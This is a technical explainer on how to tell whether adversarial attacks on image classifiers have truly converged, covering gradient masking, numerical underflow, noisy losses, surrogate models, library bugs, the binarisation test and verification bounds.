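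An evaluator could check whether the dropped images would break under a much longer attack by running one on a random sample of them. If none of 100 sampled images breaks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the dropped images would break under the same attack.

Some recent papers use simpler versions of these ideas, such as the shrinking step size in *Attention Hijacking* (2026) and the gap threshold in *DAC-LoRA* (2025).

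### Auto-PGD can still stop too early

Choosing the step size automatically fixes some bad evaluations. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 100 images for each of several defences. Without tuning, it reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-diversity defence to 0%, the same as 100 steps of PGD.

On two other defences, however, their incomplete-optimisation indicator flagged some Auto-PGD runs that used cross-entropy. For k-winners-take-all, it flagged 21% of the images. Auto-PGD left 35% of images correctly classified, while an attack that averaged the gradient over many nearby images left 9%. This model's loss fluctuates so much that some late gains may have been luck, but even those gains mean that the search had not settled.

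For Deep Neural Rejection, the indicator flagged 3% of the images. The model still classified only 2% correctly, so at least one of the three flagged images was already misclassified. A longer run could have lowered the accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, can also run out of steps. With its usual 5,000 queries, it left 20.4% of images correctly classified on the k-winners-take-all defense. When Croce and Hein allowed it 10,000 queries and ten starts, it left 8.0% of a sample of 500 images correctly classified.

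An attack can also fail without triggering a flag. On one of the detectors from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the indicator raised no flags for Auto-PGD with either objective, yet robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the DLR loss. According to Pintor and colleagues, the DLR version could not avoid rejection by the detector, and no choice of step size would have changed that.

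## When does a flat curve mislead?

A curve can go flat because of gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist but the model's gradients are zero, point in a poor direction or are mostly noise. It can also be flat because the attack ran on the wrong model. Even a good search can give a wrong result if the software returns the wrong image.

Pintor and colleagues repaired four published evaluations with problems like these, using 100 images for each:

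| Defence | Problem | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients of zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Loss differs each time | 32% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ran on another model | 74% | 1% |

### Gradients of exactly zero

Defensive distillation trains a network so that its last layer saturates and the probability of the predicted class is almost exactly 1. In the original attack on MNIST, the gradient of the cross-entropy was zero, and so was its sign, so the image never moved. The attack had enough steps. It used 50 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 30 steps would have taken any pixel to the edge of the budget.

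The attack loss curve is then a horizontal line from the first step to the last, and both measures of convergence give a perfect score. The incomplete-optimisation indicator divides the late gain by the total gain, which here is 0/0, and Pintor and colleagues record it as 0. For the stationarity gap, setting g = 0 gives

ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0 − 0 = 0

for every perturbation δ. The gap correctly shows that the gradient promises no further gain, but a gradient of zero is no evidence that the image is safe.

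A curve that never rose suggests that the attack had no usable gradient. Pintor and colleagues' unavailable-gradients indicator checks for this before the attack starts by calculating the gradient at the original image. It raises a flag if every entry is zero or if the calculation returns an error. They run the check on ten images and report a problem if it flags any of them. A zero gradient is suspicious at an image that the model classifies correctly, but it can be legitimate at the end of an attack, because the search may have reached a smooth peak.

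The fix was to compute the objective from the logits instead of the probabilities. Auto-PGD left 99% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy, more than the original attack did, but none with the DLR loss, which uses only logits.

### How a probability becomes zero

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and they round a positive number to zero if it is small enough. This is called underflow. For a model with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of the margin multiplied by q, the probability of the wrong class. If the true class leads by Δ logits, then

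q = 1 / (1 + e^Δ).

Here are the values of q for three versions of one model, which differ only in the scale of their logits and therefore make the same predictions:

| Logits (true, wrong) | Δ | q in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 300, 100 | 200 | 0 |

In the second row, the gradient is tiny but still has the right sign, so PGD can follow it. In the third row, the exact value of q is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision, the number format that most models use, rounds this to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

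In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculate that the gradient becomes exactly zero when Δ exceeds about 103 in single precision, 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision. On a CIFAR-10 model called Neural Level Sets, most images exceeded the single-precision limit, with Δ in the thousands, so even double precision would not have helped. The model's accuracy was 81.3% without an attack, 79.1% under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, and 40.1% under the same attack on the margin.

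Their own fix keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by the current value of Δ at every step, treating Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of 300 and 100 become 1.5 and 0.5, and q becomes 0.27. The attack with this fix also reduced the model's accuracy to 40.1%.

Underflow can also zero only some entries of the gradient. Yu and Xu found that as they increased Δ in half precision, the attack left more pixels unchanged and the measured robust accuracy rose. The unavailable-gradients indicator would miss this, because it requires every entry to be zero.

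### Stopping just short of success

Most models have much smaller values of Δ. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, the values were all below about 10, but dividing by Δ still improved the attack. Robust accuracy was 55.2% with ordinary cross-entropy, 53.9% with the margin and 53.2% with the rescaled loss. The lowest known figure, from a much longer combination of attacks, was 53.1%.

Yu and Xu plotted the margin over the course of the attack for images that survived the ordinary attack but not the rescaled one. Under the ordinary attack, the margin rose rapidly in the first few steps, then levelled off just below zero. Under the rescaled attack, it kept rising and crossed zero. They attribute the plateau to rounding errors in the gradient. They calculate that these errors are smallest when Δ is about 1 and grow as Δ approaches zero, which is when the attack is about to succeed.

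In Yu and Xu's experiments, switching from single to double precision hardly changed the robust accuracy that PGD measured. Double precision stores about 16 significant digits and single precision about 7, so the switch should have almost eliminated the rounding errors. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a solution, but the result also suggests that rounding was not the main cause.

Rescaling the logits changes the direction of the attack as well as its numerical accuracy, and the change in direction would occur even with perfect arithmetic. Suppose the true class's logit is 1 higher than one wrong class's and 3 higher than another's. The first wrong class then has about 7 times as much weight in the cross-entropy gradient as the second. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this ratio to about 500 million, so the attack practically ignores the second class. Dividing them by ten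 makes the weights almost equal. In another experiment on this model, the attack became stronger as more classes contributed to the gradient, which fits this explanation.

A follow-up, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025), derives the scaling factor from theory and reports better results than the earlier version. It keeps the rounding explanation, which nobody independent of the original work has confirmed here. Whether or not this explanation is right, if many margins level off just below zero, the evaluator should try another objective before adding steps.

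Switching to the margin loss is not always enough. On a ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, the margin attack was slightly weaker than the cross-entropy attack, leaving the model with 52.1% accuracy rather than 51.6%. The rescaled loss reduced accuracy to 49.8%.

### When half of the margin misleads the attack

An attack on the margin can raise the highest wrong-class score or lower the true-class score. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when these two aims pull in opposite directions and the less useful one has the larger gradient. Their illustration has a single input value that the attacker can change by up to 2 either way. These numbers show the same effect:

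| Change to the input | True-class score | Wrong-class score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| +1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| +2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −1.1 |

Near zero, moving right lowers the true-class score by about 0.8 per unit but lowers the wrong-class score by only about 0.3, so the margin rises. The attack goes right and stops at +2, where the model is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2. An attack that maximized only the wrong-class score would have gone left and found it.

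The margin's curve looks normal, rising steadily and levelling off when the input reaches the edge of the budget. The stationarity gap is zero there because the gradient points out of the allowed region, and the incomplete-optimisation indicator falls to zero after a few more steps.

In this example, a restart from near −2 would succeed. On real models, which have thousands of pixels, restarts helped much less. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary 40-step PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, and with an attack of their own called Margin Decomposition:

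| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 × 400 steps | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.5% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| Feature scattering | 68.6% | 64.1% | 42.2% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.9% | 56.0% | 39.9% |

The middle column comes from a sample of 1,000 images, but gaps of 16 to 26 points are too large to be sampling error. Momentum made the attack slightly weaker than plain PGD on all three models.

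Margin Decomposition uses 100 steps per run. For the first 20, it either raises the wrong-class score or lowers the true-class score, alternating between restarts, and for the other 80 it attacks the full margin. Its steps are also large at the start of each stage, so the change of objective may not account for all of the improvement. But in a simpler test using 20-step PGD with a fixed step size, attacking the wrong-class score alone worked better than attacking the full margin on these three models.

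The repaired attack still had not found the worst case. AutoAttack, which also targets specific wrong classes, reduced the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 36.5%.

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains the model to give some probability to every wrong class instead of all of it to the right one. They attacked models given ordinary adversarial training with and without label smoothing. Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition stayed almost the same, at 44.7% without it and 44.5% with it. A developer who used only PGD would have reported a false improvement of almost six points.

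The imbalance can be detected from the pixels where lowering the true-class score and raising the wrong-class score require opposite changes. The sizes of the margin's gradient are added up separately for the pixels where the true-class score has the stronger effect and those where the wrong-class score does. The ratio is the larger total divided by the smaller, so totals of 6 and 2 give a ratio of 3. A high ratio is a reason to attack the two scores separately, but it doesn't measure how far the evaluation is wrong. MART has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, yet it kept 51.5% accuracy under Margin Decomposition, while sensible adversarial training kept 39.9%.

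### Noisy losses

k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps between neighbouring images. Random input transformations shift, rotate or stretch the image at random before classifying it, so the same image has a different loss each time. In both cases, PGD can calculate a gradient, but following it doesn't reliably raise the loss.

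Pintor and colleagues detect this with their unstable-predictions indicator. They calculate the loss L₀ at the original image and the losses L₁, …, Lₛ at s images very close to it, then take

V = min( average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1 ).

If L₀ is 2.0 and four neighbours have losses of 1.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 0.8, the average difference is 0.75 and V is 0.75/2.0, or 37.5%. Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.001 and flag the image if V is at least 10%. V averaged 41% for k-winners-take-all, 100% for random transformations, and no more than about 3% for the other seven models they tested. Any threshold from 10% to 30% would have given the same result.

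Dividing by L₀ can cause false alarms when the objective is the margin. If an image's margin is −0.01 and the margins of nearby images differ from it by 0.002, V is 20%, even though the model may be smooth. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating V with cross-entropy or by comparing the variation with the attack's gain.

### Why one noisy curve can't show convergence

Suppose an attack makes no progress, and the loss at each step is a random draw from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The curve of the best loss so far still rises. On average it reaches about 1.5 after 10 steps, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. This looks like a search that made rapid progress and then converged.

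The incomplete-optimisation indicator doesn't detect the problem. In a 100-step run of this kind, the highest value has a 90% chance of coming before the last ten steps, in which case the late gain is zero and the image passes. The other 10% may be flagged, but only because their highest value happened to fall near the end. The raw curve is more informative here than the best-so-far curve because it keeps jumping with no upward trend.

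The remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions of the image at every step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a model transforms its input at random, the versions can come from different random transformations. K-winners-take-all has no randomness of its own, so in the attack described earlier, Pintor and colleagues added random noise to the image.

Averaging m independent gradients divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. Suppose a gradient entry has a true average of 0.05, and each calculation adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single calculation gives the right sign only 52% of the time. Averaging 100 calculations raises this to 69%, and averaging 2,000 raises it to almost 99%.

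Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 samples per step for k-winners-take-all. At that rate, a 100-step attack needs 200,000 gradient calculations per image, so it makes sense to check for noise first. They also increased the number of steps and made the attack return its best image, so averaging doesn't explain the whole drop from 67% to 9%. The incomplete-optimisation indicator still flagged 6% of images afterwards, and they say more steps or smoothing could improve the result further.

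According to the Torchattacks library's documentation, its version of Auto-PGD uses one gradient sample per step by default, so it doesn't average unless the user asks for more samples. On the model with random transformations, Auto-PGD without averaging left 12% of images correctly classified, while the repaired attack left none.

To check convergence on a noisy model, an evaluator can plot the loss averaged over a set of random samples. Ideally, the set stays the same at every step, so that changes in the curve come from changes in the image, and is separate from the samples that guide the attack. The curve is then similar to a validation curve in training.

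Randomized models also make success harder to define. If an altered image fools the model only 2% of the time, an attack that checks it 100 times has an 87% chance of recording at least one success. The evaluator should therefore classify the final image many times and report how often it fools the model, instead of counting a single success.

### Converging on the wrong model

JPEG compression rounds off fine detail in an image, and the defence applies it before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually leaves the output the same. The defence's designers therefore used the network without the compression step as a surrogate, attacking it and then testing the resulting images on the full system.

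Take a single pixel with a value of 120 and a budget of 8. Let the network's margin be 0.1 · (a − 120) − 0.25, and let the defence round a to the nearest multiple of 8:

| Pixel value | Margin on the surrogate | Value after rounding | Margin on the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.25 | 120 | −0.25 |
| 123 | +0.05 | 120 | −0.25 |
| 128 | +0.55 | 128 | +0.55 |

If an attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, it ends at 123 and rounding cancels its effect. It succeeds on both models if it continues to the edge of the budget.

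The original evaluation used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model, so its images tend to lie only just beyond the threshold. The search made only 0.002% of its progress in the last ten steps, so it had converged, but against the surrogate rather than the real model. Pintor and colleagues detect this with a transfer-failure indicator, which flags every image that fools the surrogate but not the real model, and it flagged 78% of images. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which keeps raising the loss after fooling the surrogate, reduced the real model's accuracy to 51%, compared with 74% for DeepFool, but this was still far from the worst case.

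Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack by including the compression in it. They calculated the loss using the real compression, but calculated the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In the example above, it replaces the useless gradient of the rounding step with a slope of 0.1, so the attack moves right until it reaches 128. They also used PGD to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Together, these changes reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

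Their version of the defence also had a reverse sigmoid layer, which makes gradients misleading. The attack had to approximate this layer as well, so the numbers measure the effect of JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid together.

### Returning the wrong image

Some software returns the last image of an attack even when only an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues call this silent success, and their indicator for it flags every affected image.

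In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the attack found a successful adversarial example for 23% of images but did not return it. Returning these examples would have reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 44% without any extra steps. An attack on a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs had the same fault on 12% of files. Fixing it would have lowered the detector's robust accuracy from 26% to 14%.

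In 2022, Pintor and colleagues identified the fault in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The code in Torchattacks' current documentation still has it. That code runs the chosen number of steps, ten by default, and returns the image from the last step without checking the earlier images.

It is less clear whether the other three libraries have fixed it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, says that many implementations typically return only the last image, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) says the same of "many existing libraries". Neither passage names the libraries, and both papers share authors with the 2022 study. An evaluator can check any version by recording the model's prediction at every step and comparing the number of images ever misclassified with the number the library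 reports.

*AttackBench* avoids the problem without changing the attack, by wrapping the model in code that checks every image the attack submits and saves the best one. Pintor and colleagues recommend the same kind of wrapper.

AutoAttack has a related fault in that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one. This does no harm when the attack runs directly on the model under test. But when it runs on a surrogate, AutoAttack discards altered images that failed to fool the surrogate but might still have fooled the model under test.

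Other differences in code can matter just as much. *Evaluating the Evaluators* scores each attack on how close it comes to the best combined result of all the tested attacks, over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of objective. An evaluator who knows only that a flat curve came from "Auto-PGD" can't tell which implementation produced it.

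### Rising curves that change nothing

The opposite mistake is to keep running an attack because the loss is still rising on images the model already misclassifies. With two classes, increasing the wrong logit's margin over the correct one from 0.05 to 5 raises the cross-entropy from 0.72 to 5.01 without changing robust accuracy.

Images that an attack has already broken can dominate the average loss. Suppose an attack has broken 600 of 1,000 images, and the cross-entropy on each of them is still rising by 0.05 per step, while the loss on the other 400 has stopped changing. The mean rises by 0.03 per step, or 0.3 over ten steps, which is easy to see on a plot. But robust accuracy stays at 40%, and more steps won't lower it if the attack has really converged on the other 400 images.

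The simplest solution is to plot only the surviving images, but this group changes whenever an image breaks, which can make its average loss fall suddenly. Another option is to plot the best-so-far margin for every image, counting any positive value as zero. Broken images then stay at zero, and the average rises only when a surviving image gets closer to the threshold.

Raising the loss on a misclassified image can still be useful if the attack runs on a surrogate, because an image that only just fools the surrogate may not fool the real model. Evaluators may also want to measure the worst-case loss itself, and then any increase matters even if the image is already misclassified.

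## Which tests catch what a convergence check misses?

An attack can converge and still give a badly wrong result, so evaluators also need checks that don't depend on its loss curve. They can run the attack on a problem whose answer they already know, or compare its result with that of a different attack or with a mathematical proof.

### Removing the budget

The simplest test with a known answer is to run the attack without a perturbation budget. The attacker can then turn a picture of a cat into any picture, including one of a dog that the model classifies correctly, so an adversarial example must exist. If the attack doesn't find one, the search is faulty.

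Pintor and colleagues run this test on ten images and report a problem if the attack fails on even one. They designed it to detect bad local optima, which are low peaks or flat areas where a gradient search gets stuck. On the detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, it caught the failure that their incomplete-optimisation indicator missed. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss failed on seven of the ten images even with no perturbation budget.

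An attack with no perturbation budget needs enough steps to move beyond the usual budget. The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence used 10 steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.03. The usual budget was 0.031, so removing it made no difference to what the attack could reach. The attack without a budget failed on three of ten images, but this is better evidence of too few steps than of local optima. Moving a pixel from black to white at that step size would take 334 steps.

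The most surprising results came from six published robust models, five of them from RobustBench. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on each with two objectives, and the test raised an alarm every time:

| Model | Failures without a budget, out of 10 (cross-entropy / DLR) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (cross-entropy / DLR) |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10 / 10 | 90% / 90% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 / 3 | 59% / 55% |
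| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 / 4 | 62% / 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 / 3 | 62% / 59% |
| Ding and colleagues (MMA) | 2 / 2 | 47% / 49% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 / 5 | 64% / 65% |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable and suggest adapting the attacks to each model. There is some support for this, since Auto-PGD overestimates the robustness of an MMA model from RobustBench by about 9 points compared with AutoAttack. But MMA also had the fewest failures in the table, so the number of failures is a poor guide to the size of the error.

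A failed test may also matter little within the real budget. Suppose a single pixel has a value of 120, the budget is 8, and the margin peaks at −0.10 when the pixel is at 124, falls to −1.00 at 150, and then climbs to +0.80 at 200. An unlimited attack with small steps stops at 124 and fails the test. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can't get past 128, so −0.10 is the worst case, and the ordinary attack gave the right answer.

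An attack can also pass the test and still miss an adversarial example within the budget. In the earlier case of a misleading margin, the attack moved right and stopped at +2, although the adversarial example was at −2. If the margin keeps rising to the right and crosses zero at +6, an unlimited attack succeeds by continuing right, away from the adversarial example at −2.

Some of the alarms may come from how the attack uses an unlimited budget. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget. If the budget is the whole pixel range, the first steps drive almost every pixel to black or white, and the attack may never search near the original image. The test raised no alarm when Pintor and colleagues ran it on another adversarially trained model, using ordinary PGD with 100 steps of 0.03.

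In a later benchmark with a very different result, Cinà and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 models, including one by Stutz and colleagues and one defended by k-winners-take-all. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which Auto-PGD succeeded. With no upper limit on that budget, Auto-PGD's average success rate was 100%. So it can find adversarial examples for these models if it tries several budgets, even though a single run with an unlimited budget often fails.

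An alarm is a good reason to try another objective or other target classes within the real budget. If these attacks also fail, the alarm on its own is weak evidence that the reported accuracy is too high. The number of failures is more useful than a pass or fail result. If an attack without a budget fails on 5% of all images, a test on ten images has a 40% chance of raising an alarm.

### Planting an adversarial example

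Evaluators can also keep the budget and change the model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) calls this the binarisation test because the modified classifier has only two classes.

The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. These layers convert an image into a list of numbers called features, and in an ordinary classifier the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of them. For each test image, the evaluator then does the following:

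1. Draw random images well inside the budget and label them, along with the original, as class 0.
2. Draw one or more random images at the edge of the budget and label them as class 1.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two classes by their features. If it can't do this perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack on the new model, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds anything within the budget that the model puts in class 1.

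The images from step 2 are the planted adversarial examples. The attack succeeds if it finds one of these or any other permitted image in class 1. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%.

In a one-pixel example of the test, the original value is 120, the budget is 8 and the only feature of a pixel value a is (a − 120)/8. The evaluator draws 117, 119 and 122 as inner points and plants 128. The inner points and the original have features between −0.375 and 0.25, while the planted point has a feature of 1. The new layer's boundary can fall anywhere between 0.25 and 1. A boundary at 0.625 makes 126, 127 and 128 all count as adversarial, while one at 0.95 leaves only 128.

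The position of the boundary determines how hard the test is. Ten random guesses among the 17 permitted values have an 86% chance of hitting an adversarial one with the first boundary and a 45% chance with the second. A gradient attack should do much better than guessing, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack with about as many tries as the real attack makes and compare the two success rates.

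They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or if random guessing does about as well at that difficulty. A test that is too hard can reject a good attack, because the planted adversarial examples may be harder to find than the defence's natural ones.

### How published evaluations did

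Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, so these failures confirmed what was known. The other two failures are stronger evidence for the test, because nobody had broken those defences before.

Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their defence, but the original attack scored only 4% on the test. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a mistake in the evaluation code. Batch normalisation kept updating its statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. After they froze the statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 100% and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

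The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which is meant to reject altered images. An attack on a detector has to fool the classifier without being rejected, so Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted images are ones the detector accepts. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might do well on one version by luck, but is unlikely to do well on both.

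The original attack on this detector scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

The test also ranked three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues in line with their earlier results. PGD had left 32.32% of images correctly classified, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted images, the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB still succeeded every time.

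Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, which evaluated a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack itself worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted class instead of the true class. On images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly.

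The other was the evaluation of feature scattering, where the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues could not make it harder with their settings, but they suspect that many more inner points would help.

Reducing the problem to two classes also hides some faults. For example, Auto-PGD's poor choice of wrong classes on the MMA model couldn't show up with only one wrong class. Replacing the last layer can hide faults in the original one too. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer so its logits have a similar range to the old ones, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

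Four of the improved attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. They had found enough adversarial examples to refute the original claims, but a better attack might find more.

### When blind search wins

A simpler check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. An attack with full access to the model should normally do better than one that uses only the model's output scores. If the gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradients may be misleading.

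RobustBench applies this check automatically. AutoAttack runs its three gradient-based attacks first, then Square Attack on the images the model still classifies correctly. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 images in a test set of 10,000, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of the k-winners-take-all model. Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, and AutoAttack as a whole left it at 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced the accuracy to 7.40%. In 2021, the model was the only one on the leaderboard with this warning.

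*Less Is More* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust models, Square Attack broke almost no further images at a budget of 8/255. On a fourth, whose defence relied on masked gradients, it raised the success rate from about 76% to 86%. The paper concludes that the first two attacks are enough for ordinary robust models. For one of the three robust models, stopping after those two would have cut the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 6,683 to 1,440. But evaluators usually don't know in advance whether a model masks its gradients, and if they leave out Square Attack, they lose a test that can reveal it.

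The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning. Pintor and colleagues point out that blind search is difficult, so it can miss the same adversarial examples as the gradient attack. Whether a warning appears also depends on which gradient attack the evaluator compares with blind search. In Croce and Hein's results for the model with feature scattering, Square Attack would have given a clear warning after Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but added little after targeted Auto-PGD.

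### Warnings about the model itself

AutoAttack also warns users about models it wasn't designed for. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Calculating gradients through such a loop is difficult or takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues say that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack works well on all of them.

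Users can miss AutoAttack's warnings, or weaken their evaluation by following them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models that strongly mask gradients even though they are fully differentiable. When these models form a randomised ensemble, AutoAttack prints an easily missed warning that suggests using its randomised version. That version contains only gradient attacks, which can fail on these models. A user who switches to it loses Square Attack, the only attack in the standard version that doesn't need gradients.

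### Comparing with the best known result

Square Attack is only one alternative. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. Their optimality score, mentioned earlier, measures how close an attack comes to the best combined result.

Each attack produces a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. Write A for that area, A* for the area under the combined curve, ρ for the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ for the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image. Then

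optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest budgets at which any attack breaks them are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 8, and A* = 5, the average of those budgets. If one attack needs budgets of 3, 4, 8 and 12, the 12 counts as 8 because the curve ends at ε₀. The attack's area is (3 + 4 + 8 + 8)/4 = 5.75, and its optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 75%.

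Cinà and colleagues let each attack use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. These are some of their averages over five CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ norm:

| Implementation | Success without a budget limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD, original code | 100% | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD, original code | 100% | 97.5% |
| PGD, AdvLib library | 100% | 93.2% |
| Auto-PGD, ART library | 94.5% | 77.5% |
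| One-step FGSM, weakest version | 97.6% | 62.9% |

FGSM takes only one step, yet it succeeded on almost every image once the budget was large enough. With no limit on the budget, its success rate was higher than that of ART's Auto-PGD, although its optimality was much lower. An attack's success rate without a budget limit is therefore a poor guide to how well it works at small budgets.

Low scores don't always mean the code is wrong. ART's Auto-PGD uses five random starts by default, compared with one in the original. With a fixed number of passes, the extra starts leave fewer passes for trying smaller budgets. A reimplementation can also score higher than the original. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy.

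They also found outright errors. For example, one library's version of DeepFool can crash while processing a batch of images, and one version of another attack crashes unless its starting points already fool the model on every image.

An optimality of 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best result in the benchmark. If all the attacks miss the same adversarial example, the miss doesn't lower their scores. No attack averaged 100% over the models, so combining several should give a better estimate than relying on the top one.

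### A bound from below

More attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. An evaluator needs certificates, which provide a lower bound, to find out how far the upper bound might still fall. Formal verification software produces certificates by trying to prove that no perturbation within the budget can make the margin positive.

Suppose an attacker can change one input by δ, between −1 and 1, and the network computes

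margin = max(0, δ) + max(0, −δ) − 1.5.

Each of the first two terms lies between 0 and 1. A quick verifier that bounds them separately gets an upper bound of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = +0.5 on the margin, so it can't rule out an adversarial example. But one of the two terms is always zero, so the true maximum is −0.5. An attack that reaches this value has found the worst case, but its result doesn't prove that.

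A more careful verifier treats positive and negative values of δ as separate cases. In each case only one term can be above zero, so the margin is at most −0.5 and the image is provably safe. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 20 units can require more than a million. Verifiers can often rule out many cases early, though Croce and colleagues said in 2021 that exact methods did not scale to large enough models.

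Images that neither method can settle create a gap between the two bounds. Suppose an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves that 450 are safe. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because the other 150 images may or may not be safe. A better attack might lower the upper bound, and a better verifier might raise the lower one.

A proof that an individual image is safe settles the question of convergence for that image, because more attack steps can't break it. If an attack breaks it anyway, there must be a mistake in the attack, the verifier or the way the evaluator set them up.

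Developers can narrow the gap by training a model for verification, as with the MNIST model described at the start, but Zimmermann and colleagues note that such models were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. RobustBench reports only upper bounds because they are usually much closer to the true value than lower bounds are.

### Putting the checks in order

Pintor and colleagues recommend running their six checks in an order that avoids wasted attacks:

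1. On a small random sample, check for gradients that are zero or unavailable.
2. On the same sample, check whether the loss jumps around between nearby images.
3. Fix either problem, run the attack on every image, and check whether it found adversarial examples that it failed to return.
4. Check whether it was still making progress in its last steps.
5. Check whether its images fool a surrogate but not the real model.
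6. If none of this explains why the attack fails, remove the budget and try again on a small sample.

The first two checks come before the attack because attacking every image with useless gradients is pointless. A noisy loss also makes the fourth check untrustworthy. After the third, fourth and fifth checks, the evaluator fixes any problem and repeats the attack on the affected images.

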